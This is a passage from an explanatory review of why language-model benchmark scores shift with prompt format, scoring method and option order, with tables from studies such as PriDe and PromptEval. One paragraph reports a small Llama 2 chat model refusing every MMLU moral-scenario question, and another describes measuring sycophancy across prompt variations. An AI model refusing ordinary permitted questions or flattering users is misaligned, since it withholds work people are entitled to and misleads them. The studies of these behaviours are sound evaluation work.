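To get $D$, one takes the number of places each model moves from one ranking to the other, squares it, and adds up the squares. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. The averages over all pairs of templates were these:

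| Test | Models compared | Likelihood or rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59.) The MATH result fits the explanation especially well. The conventional scorer for MATH is a program that simplifies two mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal, so it accepts a right answer in many forms. Replacing it with a judge made almost no difference.

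Hua and colleagues also found this steadiness in older models. When the judge scored the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 2023, average accuracy rose from 37% to 56% and the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2. For an early Mistral model of the same size, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 points to 1.0. Some of the sensitivity that researchers found in models of that generation therefore came from the scoring.

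Ranking stability improved less than the figure for ARC-Challenge suggests. On GPQA, the correlation for the four open models was only 0.50 even with the judge. It rises to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, but adding models that are easy to tell apart makes any ranking look more stable.

### First tokens and written replies

If likelihood scoring causes the sensitivity, reading the written reply should help most with models whose first token often disagrees with what they write. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two disagreed, and whether reading the reply helped, for four chat models of that time on MMLU. They told each model to answer with a single letter and trained a separate model to identify the chosen option from the reply.

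They also measured how much a model's answer to a question varied when they reordered the options. Their measure is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i P(A_i) \log_2 P(A_i),$$

where $P(A_i)$ is the share of runs in which the model chose answer $A_i$. It is 0 if the model chooses the same answer every time and 1 if it divides its choices evenly between two answers.

| Model | First token differs from reply | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, reply | Entropy, first token | Entropy, reply |
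|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The gain in accuracy grows with the disagreement, from almost nothing for Mistral to 20.6 points for Gemma. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:" despite the instruction, and Llama 2 began with a space. To account for this, the researchers also looked at the second or third token. This made the likelihood results slightly steadier, but the written replies remained steadier than those results.

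Scoring the written reply instead of the first token removed about a third of the entropy for the three models whose replies often contradicted that token. No scoring method could remove the rest, because the models wrote different answers when the options moved. Reordering the options also changed the written answers more than typing errors or swapped words did. That comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the researchers took a majority vote over five option orders for the other changes, which smooths out some of the variation.

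*My Answer is C*, by largely the same team, shows how a prompt can distort likelihood scoring. Wang and colleagues asked models opinion questions from public surveys, and one version of the prompt included an example of the layout with placeholder options and the line "Answer: C". Under likelihood scoring, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt asked it to begin with a letter and gave no example. Its written answers mostly responded to the question rather than copying the example, and were spread much more evenly over the options. But when the example line read "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token choices and the written answers moved towards A and B.

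Reading the replies can also lower a score. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it failed that subject completely when the researchers read its replies. Likelihood scoring gave it a normal score, because comparing four probabilities always produces a choice. That score reflects what the model could tell about the questions, even though a user would have received only refusals.

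### Replies that software cannot read

Scoring generated answers with a rigid rule brings the problem back in another form. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how much of the effect comes from replies that a program can't interpret. He put the same questions into five wrappers, meaning the formatting and output instructions around a question. One required the final answer alone, and another required JSON, a strict data layout common in software. Two required labelled lines, one with markers at the beginning and end and one without, and the last required some reasoning followed by an answer line. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven tests, five times per wrapper, for a total of 140,000 replies.

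If the program could not extract an answer, the reply counted as wrong. Mehta calculated two ranges for each model and test, one for accuracy and one for the share of replies the program could read. The first is his Format Sensitivity Index and is the same as the spread. These are the averages over the seven tests, in percentage points:

| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of readable share |
|---|---|---|
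| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, got the worst results with JSON. The prompt forbade Markdown, a simple markup for text, but 85.3% of the replies opened with a Markdown code-block marker. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and the measured accuracy was 0.7%. The same model scored above 75% with another wrapper, so it could evidently answer many of the questions correctly.

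Across the 140 combinations of model, test and wrapper, accuracy correlated with the readable share at 0.825. Mehta also fitted a regression that allows for differences between models, tests and wrappers, and found that an extra 10 points of readable replies went with about 8 extra points of accuracy. The formula at the start of this section predicts roughly the same increase if the models get about 80% of their readable replies right and the format affects only the readable share.

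The scoring method creates some of this correlation because it counts unreadable replies as wrong. Accuracy can never exceed the share of readable replies, so if only 3% are readable, accuracy is at most 3%, whatever the model knows. Mehta also cut every reply off after 24 tokens, about the length of one sentence. A model that followed the instruction to reason first could easily run out of room before its answer line, which would make its reply unreadable. Qwen's results are cleaner evidence. The program could read almost all of Qwen's replies, and Qwen's accuracy varied by only 2.4 points, little enough for chance to explain much of it. But Qwen was by far the largest of the four models, and one model isn't enough to tell whether its accuracy was stable because its replies were readable or because it was large.

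Whether a reply that software can't parse is an artefact depends on who needs the answer. A person can still read the right letter inside a block of code, but a booking system that expects bare JSON stops working, so the model's sensitivity to format is a real problem for the system's owner. Developers can often avoid this by restricting the model's output to valid JSON as it generates each token, which Mehta recommends but did not test.

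### What a better scorer leaves behind

The best evidence against the full claim comes from Hua and colleagues themselves. To check their judge, they had three students mark replies by hand. For each of the six tests, the students marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was Gemma 2 for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1 mini for the others. The table shows the share of questions on which the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

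| Test | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as a sign of stability, but on almost half of the GPQA questions, Gemma 2 was right with some templates and wrong with others. Students judged these replies, so a rigid automatic scorer can't be responsible. However, they marked ambiguous replies as wrong, so a few of the changes may come from unclear wording.

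The 52% makes the model look less steady than it was, because a single deviating template out of 12 is enough to rule out a question. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. For GPQA it was 0.67, which implies that two randomly chosen templates differed in correctness on at most 16.5% of the questions. But the 52% can also hide instability, because it is based only on whether each answer was right and ignores changes from one wrong option to another. The share of questions with the same answer throughout could therefore be well below 52%.

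On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy was half a point, yet 7 of the 50 questions that the students checked changed between right and wrong. The gains and losses must have nearly cancelled out. A good judge thus removes most of the variation in the score, which is what matters for a ranking, but a user who asks one question in one format could still get a wrong answer where another format would have produced a right one. On MATH, the templates also came with different few-shot examples, so layout alone may not have caused the changes.

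None of the 12 templates changes the order of the options, so the study cannot show whether models favour a position in the list. The written answers in *Look at the Text* suggest that a better scorer would not eliminate the effect of order.

A judge is also a language model with its own prompt. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o mini 100 versions of a judging prompt and had it rate the replies of four chat models. The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the versions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions. GPT-4o mini preferred the same reply under both prompts on eight questions and GPT-4.1 mini on seven, though ten questions are too few for a reliable rate.

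Those judges rated the quality of open-ended replies. Checking whether a reply matches a known answer is much easier, and the choice of judge seems to matter less there. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings was 0.96 instead of 0.95. But the standard deviation of Gemini's own accuracy fell from 2.0 points to 0.5. If both judges scored the same replies, the extra variation came from the judging.

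The second explanation also depends on part of the first. A scorer can miss more right answers in one format than in another only if the format changes how the model words its reply, and the first explanation gives a reason why it would. The explanations differ on how much the format also changes the answer itself. The work with better scorers suggests that on easy questions the format mostly changes only the wording, while on hard ones, such as those in GPQA, it often changes the answer too.

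### What one format's score can support

A single score depends on the model, the format and the scorer together, and how well it can rank two models depends on the size of the gap between them. With the judge as scorer, the four open models averaged 82.6% (Llama 3.1), 83.5% (Ministral), 85.9% (Qwen 2) and 90.3% (Gemma 2) over the 12 templates of ARC-Challenge, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.1 points. Gemma 2's lead of 4.4 points over Qwen 2 is about six times the expected standard deviation of the difference between them, so almost any template would put Gemma 2 ahead.

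Ministral leads Llama 3.1 by only 0.9 points, and the expected deviation of the difference is about 1.5. If the two scores vary independently and follow a bell curve, Llama 3.1 would come out ahead in about 27% of templates, or three in 12. Results from one template therefore can't establish which model is better, however many questions it covers. Under likelihood scoring, rankings can reverse even when the gap is larger, as the FormatSpread experiments showed.

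Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, concluded that testers should use many prompts and report a summary of the results. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 instructions, most of them paraphrases by GPT-3.5. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every instruction and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. They tested each instruction on only 100 questions, so chance accounts for some of the disagreement.

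The study also contains results that look like scoring failures or misunderstandings. One task offers two words and asks which of them rhymes with a third. With cat as the third word, an instruction of this type would read:

```
Which word is a rhyme for "cat", "hat" or "dog"?
```

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was right 8% of the time with this wording and 85% of the time with a colon in place of the comma. Guessing would give 50%. But the comma isn't meaningless here. A reader could take the sentence as a request for any word that rhymes with cat, hat or dog, and "bat" would be a correct answer.

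Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summaries for different users. A company that will build one fixed prompt into its product can look for the best one, so it should compare the models' maximum scores. A developer who wants to describe a model in general should report the average. For products in which users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score,

$$\text{CPS} = \text{Max} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{Max} - \text{Avg})\bigr),$$

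which is high only if the best result is good and the average is close to it. On the rhyming task, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, which gives 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. It tied for first place by its maximum, but a user with an ordinary prompt would have got poor results.

The instruction that comes with a test may not be typical either. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated four OpenAI models' average scores across paraphrased instructions on the ten simple tasks. In 72.5% of cases, the model scored higher with the original instruction than it did on average with the paraphrases. Davinci, the oldest of the four, scored an average of 21 points higher with the original.

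### Estimating the scores from a few runs

Running 100 prompt templates on every question takes 100 times as many runs as a normal test. PromptEval, a method from Polo and colleagues, estimates all 100 scores with about as many runs as two normal tests. The simplest way to reduce the number of runs would be to test each template on a few questions and take the average. But with 200 runs spread over 100 templates, each template gets two questions, so its average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A template that happened to get two easy questions would also look better than it is.

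PromptEval corrects for this with a model from educational testing, the Rasch model, which psychologists use to compare pupils who have answered different questions. Here the templates take the place of the pupils. Template $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the probability of a right answer is

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

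For a question of difficulty 0, a template of strength 0 gives a probability of 0.50 and a template of strength 1 gives 0.73. The method has four steps:

1. The program selects pairs of a template and a question at random, but keeps the number of runs roughly equal for every template and for every question.
2. The language model answers, and the tester marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The program finds the strengths and difficulties under which the observed marks are most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression and takes a few seconds.
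4. For each template, it adds the observed marks to the predicted probabilities for the questions that the template did not get, and divides by the number of questions.

If $J$ is the number of questions and $\mathcal{J}_i$ the set that template $i$ received, the estimated score is

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{J} \left( \sum_{j \in \mathcal{J}_i} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{J}_i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat\theta_i - \hat\beta_j)}} \right).$$

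Sorting the 100 estimates gives the whole distribution, including the median and the worst 5%. Two runs are very little evidence about a template's strength, so better versions of PromptEval predict that strength from features of the template, such as its colons and line breaks or a numerical summary of its text. This lets results from one template improve the estimates for similar ones.

Polo and colleagues compared the estimates with full results from three test collections, and PromptEval was more accurate than simple averaging in all three. Often 200 runs were enough for a good estimate of the median, but the extremes usually needed more. The spread depends only on the extremes, so it is the hardest quantity to estimate from few runs. The Rasch model has no term for a template that helps with some questions and hurts with others. This matters little for average scores, but it means that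 PromptEval can't replace a direct count of flips. A tester still has to choose the 100 templates, and a biased selection will bias the distribution.

To check their method, Polo and colleagues ran 15 open-weight models on all of MMLU with 100 formats generated in the manner of FormatSpread. Within a single subject, the average spread was around 10 points for most models. Some of this spread is due to chance, because a subject has only about 250 questions on average and taking the maximum over 100 formats favors lucky results. The spread in the average score across all 57 subjects was relatively small. For most models, formats that did well in one subject did not consistently do well in others, so the differences partly cancelled out. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had the highest average in every format. Testing with one format can therefore identify a clear leader on a broad average,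 but showing that one model is better at a single subject, such as law or chemistry, requires several formats.

### Tests of behaviour

Prompt variation also matters for tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it is honest, flatters the user or relies on stereotypes. Testers often use a judge to score these, and in those cases likelihood scoring does not cause any variation in the results. But the judge may have no reference answer to compare a reply with.

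In mid-2026 a group on an AI safety course spent five days testing this on 14 models. They took prompts from tests of honesty and attempted persuasion, wrote their own test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and had GPT-4o mini produce 26 variations of each prompt, from typing errors to changes of tone. To measure how much the results varied by chance, they ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

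The results were noisy. More capable models were not clearly steadier, and changes in tone did not have clearly larger effects than changes in formatting. In the sycophancy test, changing the prompt moved almost every model's score more than rerunning the same prompt did, but this pattern was weaker in the other two tests. Presenting the situation as hypothetical was the only variation with a consistent effect. It made the models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. But a hypothetical framing changes the meaning of a request, so this result is poor evidence about formatting. The project used only two or three original prompts per test, which is too few to show how common such effects are.

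Hida (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, reports that the effect of a format change can differ between categories of social bias, so a test with one format may misjudge which groups a model treats unfairly. A prompt that improves task performance doesn't necessarily reduce bias. Across the advanced models in the study, sensitivity was linked to the ambiguity of the test items. The scoring explanation gives no particular reason to expect this link, since a scorer can misread a reply to a clear question just as easily. The link would make sense if format influences the answer when a model has no firm one.

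## The view that the model knows the answer but is biased towards a letter or place

The third explanation attributes the effect of option order, which Wang and colleagues found even in written replies, to a bias in the final choice. On this view, the model compares the contents of the options and rates one as more likely, for example oxide over sulfide. It also has a separate bias towards certain letters or places in the list, regardless of the options' contents. The answer depends on both, so a strong enough bias can override the comparison.

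If this view is right, researchers should be able to measure the model's preference for a letter or place separately, remove it, and get more accurate answers. The preference should also be about the same for every question, because it doesn't depend on what the options say.

### A belief multiplied by a preference

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, write the view as a product:

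$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\, P_{\text{belief}}(o_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is an option label, $o_i$ is the content listed under it, and $Z$ is the number that makes the results add up to 1. The prior is the probability the model gives the label regardless of the content, and the belief is the probability it gives the content regardless of the label.

Suppose the silicon question lists sulfide first and oxide second, and the model has a prior of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter:

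| Option | Belief | Prior | Product | Observed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sulfide | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 46.2% |
| B. Oxide | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 30.8% |
| C. Fluoride | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 11.5% |
| D. Metallic element | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 11.5% |

The model chooses A, sulfide, although its belief in oxide is stronger. Swapping the first two contents changes the product for A to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the product for B to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The model still chooses A, which is now oxide, the right answer.

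This prior doubles the weight of whichever option is at A, so it can change the model's choice only when the model's belief in its preferred option is less than twice its belief in the option at A. If the belief were 0.7 for oxide and 0.1 for sulfide, the model would choose oxide in any position.

### Letters or places

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models from 2023 on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. To measure the effect of position, they put the right answer in the same place in every question. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% with the right answer always at A, and 41.2% with it always at D. The 40-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Falcon showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.3% with the right answer at A and 69.1% with it at D. Models of different sizes in the same family, trained on the same data, preferred different letters,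 so these preferences can't come only from some letters being correct more often in the training text.

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two kinds of prompt to separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its place. One shuffled the letters, so B might come first in one question and last in the next. The other left out the letters, so the model had to write out the text of its choice. The table shows how much the model's accuracy varied with the location of the right answer, measured by the standard deviation that Hanna and Feng also use.

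| Prompt | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the usual order | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling the letters left the differences in GPT-3.5's accuracy between them about the same size. If the model had simply favoured a place, shuffling would have spread that advantage evenly over the letters and almost removed the differences. Without letters, only a preference for a place could make the accuracies uneven, and little unevenness remained. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias is the main cause and position bias a weaker, less regular cause.

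The evidence is less clear for the other models. Averaged over all 20 models, the unevenness on MMLU fell from 12.4 to 6.0 points when the letters were removed, so about half remained. It rose slightly for the two larger Llama 2 base models. Removing the letters also changed the task, because the testers then had to score the open models by the likelihood of each option's full text. Average accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and by 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

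Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated letters from places in another way. They either kept the options where they were and ran the letters backwards from D to A, or let each option keep its letter and reversed the list. These are the flip rates on MMLU:

| Model | Only the letters reversed | Only the order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0% | 32.1% |
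| GPT-3.5 | 24.2% | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion parameters | 55.1% | 49.6% |

Across six tests, the three commercial models were more sensitive to answer order than to answer letters in 17 of 18 cases. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern. For GPT-3.5, these results suggest a bias towards position rather than the bias towards letters suggested by the earlier study, though this study used a slightly later version of the model.

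The two results are compatible because uneven accuracy shows only a preference for the same letter or position on most questions, while a flip rate also counts changes that cancel out, as they largely did for Claude Haiku 4.5. Letters could therefore cause most of GPT-3.5's consistent preference while order causes more of its answer changes.

### Evidence for places from 2026

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Ovcharov tested newer models on a Ukrainian examination for judges. He hid the questions and showed only the four options, which gives any preference for a letter or place more influence on the choice. With Latin letters as labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time and the last 41.5%. With Cyrillic letters the figures were 9.8% and 47.7%, and with digits 9.0% and 31.0%. Changing the labels barely affected how often the model picked the first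 option, but it did change how often it picked the last. Ovcharov concludes that the bias depends mainly on place and secondarily on the label.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the test allows. All three sets of labels were in their normal order, so the first option always had the first label of its series. A model that avoids A might avoid 1 for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues had also replaced the letters with digits and found no remarkable reduction in bias, but they took this as support for label bias. The same kind of result can't support both explanations, and only breaking the usual order of the labels can separate them.

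Ovcharov's other experiment is better evidence for the general view. He placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, still without showing the question. If a model ignored the content of the answers, its accuracy for each position would equal the rate at which it picked that position, so the four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the right answer first and 65.0% with it last, and its four accuracies added up to 142.7%. It therefore strongly preferred some positions but also used the content. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 200.9% and differed by only 8.5 points, so a model can use the content well and have almost no position preference.

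In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 160 numbered options, with the right answers spread evenly over the list. On a medical diagnosis task with 160 options, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 81% of its answers from the first fifth of the list, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 took 46%. The models still favoured early options when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so a preference for low numbers can't explain that result.

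This is good evidence for position bias in long lists, but such a prompt can exceed 14,000 tokens, and comparing 160 candidates is a different task from choosing among four. Together, the studies support label bias as the main source of GPT-3.5's consistent tendency to favor certain options in 2023, but not as a general rule. Because they differ in their models, list lengths and measures, they can't show whether newer models have moved from one bias to the other.

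### How the chosen content gets its letter

If a model judges the options and produces a letter in separate steps, it could judge well and still produce the wrong letter. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) called the ability to connect an option's content with its label "symbol binding". They found that this ability varied greatly between models. A model that was good at it did much better when it chose among labelled options than when testers scored each answer text separately.

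Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, built a task that requires little beyond handling the multiple-choice format. A typical prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists yellow among four labelled colours. Without the list, every model they tested gave the right colour every time, so any errors with the list must come from the format. Olmo, a 7-billion-parameter open model, went from near chance to almost 100% accuracy on this task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, but still did poorly on harder tests at that stage.

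This shows that binding is a separate skill. But many of the trained models were nearly perfect on the colour task and still made many mistakes on MMLU, so a general inability to bind contents to letters can't explain those mistakes. On hard questions, however, the scores of the four letters were closer together, which would make it easier for a small preference to change the choice.

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for where the model produces the letter by copying the last token's hidden state between runs, as Liu and Chu did. The runs used two versions of a question with the right answer in different places. In the instruction-tuned Olmo, copying the state at layer 24 of 32 was enough to change the chosen letter. A single attention head, one of the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, accounted for most of this effect. Later layers raised the probability of the chosen letter.

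The process took longer with the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X. The middle layers gave some probability to A, B, C and D, although the prompt did not use those letters as labels, and the model switched to the right labels only at layer 29. A small Qwen model did the same. These results directly show a habit of answering with familiar letters inside the model. But Wiegreffe and colleagues studied questions that the models answered correctly, so the later layers had overcome the habit in these cases. It is still unclear whether the habit causes errors on other questions.

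An earlier study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), found a small group of attention heads that promote the right letter in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Its explanation of what these heads compute held only partly with random labels, so the binding process is more complicated than looking up the first, second or third letter of the alphabet.

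The third explanation requires the model to judge the options before it picks a letter. The best evidence for this order comes from Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They trained simple classifiers to predict the chosen answer from the hidden states of two small models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, then shuffled the labels without retraining the classifiers. From the hidden states just after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the place of the chosen content but not its new letter. From those at the end of the prompt, immediately before the answer, they could identify the letter but no longer the place.

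To test whether the models use such information, Wong and colleagues also changed the hidden states. After each option, the models had a signal for whether that option was correct, and the researchers swapped this signal between the right option and a wrong one. In Llama, the swap raised the score of the wrong option's letter 75% to 87% of the way to the level it has when that letter is right. In Qwen, it raised the score 38% to 45% of the way. The models therefore use this signal when they choose a letter. Changing the information about which option wins overall had a large effect right before the answer but almost none just after the last option, so the earlier information may be only a by-product.

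These results support a separate judgement, but they don't show that a bias distorts it, because Wong and colleagues did not measure preferences for letters or places. A training experiment by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, comes closer. They found that the bias persisted after ordinary training on multiple-choice questions, but fell significantly when they changed the training to connect each label with its content. This would be expected if weak binding between labels and content allows the bias, although the new training may have changed other things too.

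### Why left-to-right processing can favour a place

A model's preference for certain places could come from left-to-right processing, in which every token can use information from the first token but no other token can use information from the last. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this as a network of one-way connections that favours early positions before the model has learned anything about the text.

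The advantage grows from layer to layer. The table shows this for a text of three tokens, assuming that in every layer each token takes an equal share from itself and every earlier token. It gives the share of the third token's state that comes from each original token after each layer.

| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
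| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

In the second layer, the third token again takes a third from each token, but half of the second token's state already comes from the first. The first token therefore influences the third both directly and through the other states. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that, as layers are added, what each token draws on converges exponentially towards the first token in the sequence, regardless of the text's content.

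Real models can counteract this by learning to attend more to relevant tokens and by passing each token's own state directly to the next layer, which the example leaves out. The first token of a prompt usually belongs to the instruction or the question, so option A benefits only from coming before the other options.

The theory predicts an advantage for early options, which fits the results with long lists but not those for Sonnet 4.6, which avoided the first option and favoured the last. Lin and colleagues also compared attention with choices, using lists of 80 options. Llama 3.1 spread its attention fairly evenly over the list, and the small model Phi-4-mini attended more to the later options, but both chose early ones. This rules out the simple account in which a model chooses the options it attends to most. Left-to-right processing could still be a cause, because attention can carry information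 without determining how the model uses it.

### Estimating the preference

PriDe, the correction method from Zheng and colleagues, estimates the prior and divides it out. It doesn't need the right answers, and it works as follows:

1. The tester takes a small sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. For each of these, the model answers several times while the contents rotate under fixed letters. With four options there are four runs, and every content appears once under every letter.
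3. For each letter, the program averages the logarithm of its probability over the runs. It then converts the averages into probabilities that add up to 1, which gives a prior for that question.
4. It averages these priors over the sample.
5. For all other questions, the model answers once, and the program divides each letter's probability by the average prior.

With $n$ options and therefore $n$ rotations $I$, the third step is

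$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) \propto \exp\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{I} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid I) \right).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product of prior and belief into a sum. Over the four rotations, each letter is paired once with each of the four beliefs, so the beliefs contribute the same total to every letter. Any remaining difference between letters must come from the prior.

In the silicon example, the method recovers the prior of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the other letters. Dividing the observed 46.2% by 0.4 gives 1.15 for sulfide, and dividing 30.8% by 0.2 gives 1.54 for oxide. Scaling the four results to add up to 1 gives the original beliefs, with oxide as the most likely answer.

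With a 5% sample, PriDe needs only 15% more runs than an ordinary test. The letters stay in their usual order, so the estimated prior combines label bias and position bias. The method can correct for both without separating them.

The derivation assumes that the order of the options doesn't affect the model's belief about their contents. This is doubtful because the model processes text from left to right and reaches the first option before it has any others to compare it with. The last step also assumes that one prior fits all questions.

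### Is the preference the same for every question?

Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated prior was almost the same whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions. They took this as a sign that the bias is similar from question to question. However, 2% of MMLU is about 280 questions, and an average over that many will usually be stable even if the bias differs widely between questions.

A more direct test needs only two option orders. In the silicon example, A is 1.5 times as probable as B in the first order and 2.67 times as probable after the swap. Multiplying these ratios cancels the model's beliefs about the answers and gives 4. The square root of 4 is 2, so the prior for A is twice the prior for B. If this ratio varied widely between questions, that would mean the preference depends on the question or the product formula is wrong.

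Several of the published results suggest that the prior is only partly constant. An average prior from one subject area reduced the bias in others, but accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different. Few-shot examples could reverse a preference. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA avoided C without examples and favoured it with five. The correction also worked much better for some models than for others, as this table of the unevenness in accuracy on MMLU shows:

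| Model | Before | After PriDe with a 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 23.0 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.1 | 5.7 |

A single preference accounts for most of the bias in the first two models, but less than a third of it in the 70-billion-parameter chat model. In the base model of that size, the correction made accuracy more uneven.

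### Are the recovered answers better?

If the bias hides correct judgements, removing it should raise accuracy. Zheng and colleagues compared PriDe with the more expensive method of averaging each option's probability over all the rotations for every question. These are the average gains for the 20 models, in accuracy points:

| Test | PriDe with a 5% sample | Averaging over rotations |
|---|---|---|
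| MMLU | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7 | 7.9 |

Part of PriDe's gain also comes from averaging, which the method uses to answer the sampled questions. On MMLU, this should contribute about 5% of 4.9 points, or 0.2, so dividing by the prior adds about 1 point. The results with a 40% sample give almost the same estimate. A constant preference therefore explains only about a fifth of the accuracy that averaging recovers. The rest may come from preferences that differ between questions, or from other variation that averaging smooths out.

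PriDe changed 4.0% of GPT-3.5's answers on MMLU. Of these changes, 40.8% were from wrong to right, 34.5% were from right to wrong, and the rest were from one wrong answer to another. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, 31.8% of the changes were from wrong to right and 30.3% were from right to wrong, so PriDe corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

This is roughly what the product formula predicts. In the silicon example, the correction changes the answer from one with a belief of 0.3 to one with a belief of 0.4. If such beliefs are accurate, 40% of the changes across many similar questions would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and 30% would do the reverse. GPT-3.5's figures are close to that. Before the correction, its average probability for the chosen answer was 0.46 on the questions where the answer changed, compared with 0.86 on all questions. In these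 cases the bias had mostly displaced a slightly better guess, so saying that the model knew the answer would be an exaggeration.

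## The view that order only decides questions the model is unsure of

The fourth explanation is that order matters only when the model's leading options are nearly tied, because an option's letter or position can then break the tie. This view starts from cases like the GPT-3.5 answers that PriDe changed, where the model had usually been unsure already. In its strongest form, the view treats sensitivity to order as a measure of how unsure the model is. A high flip rate would then mean that a test contains many questions the model finds hard, and it would reveal little about how the model handles questions it can answer.

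If order only decides questions the model is unsure of, flips should cluster on questions where the leading options are close, and they should become rarer as accuracy rises. Removing information the model needs should cause more flips.

### The best and worst order for each question

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed a version of this view in 2023, after testing GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. To measure how far order alone could move a score, they compared each model's score using the best order for each question with its score using the worst. The gap between the two scores is the share of questions that the model got right in some orders and wrong in others.

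| Questions | Options | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: gap | InstructGPT: accuracy | InstructGPT: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
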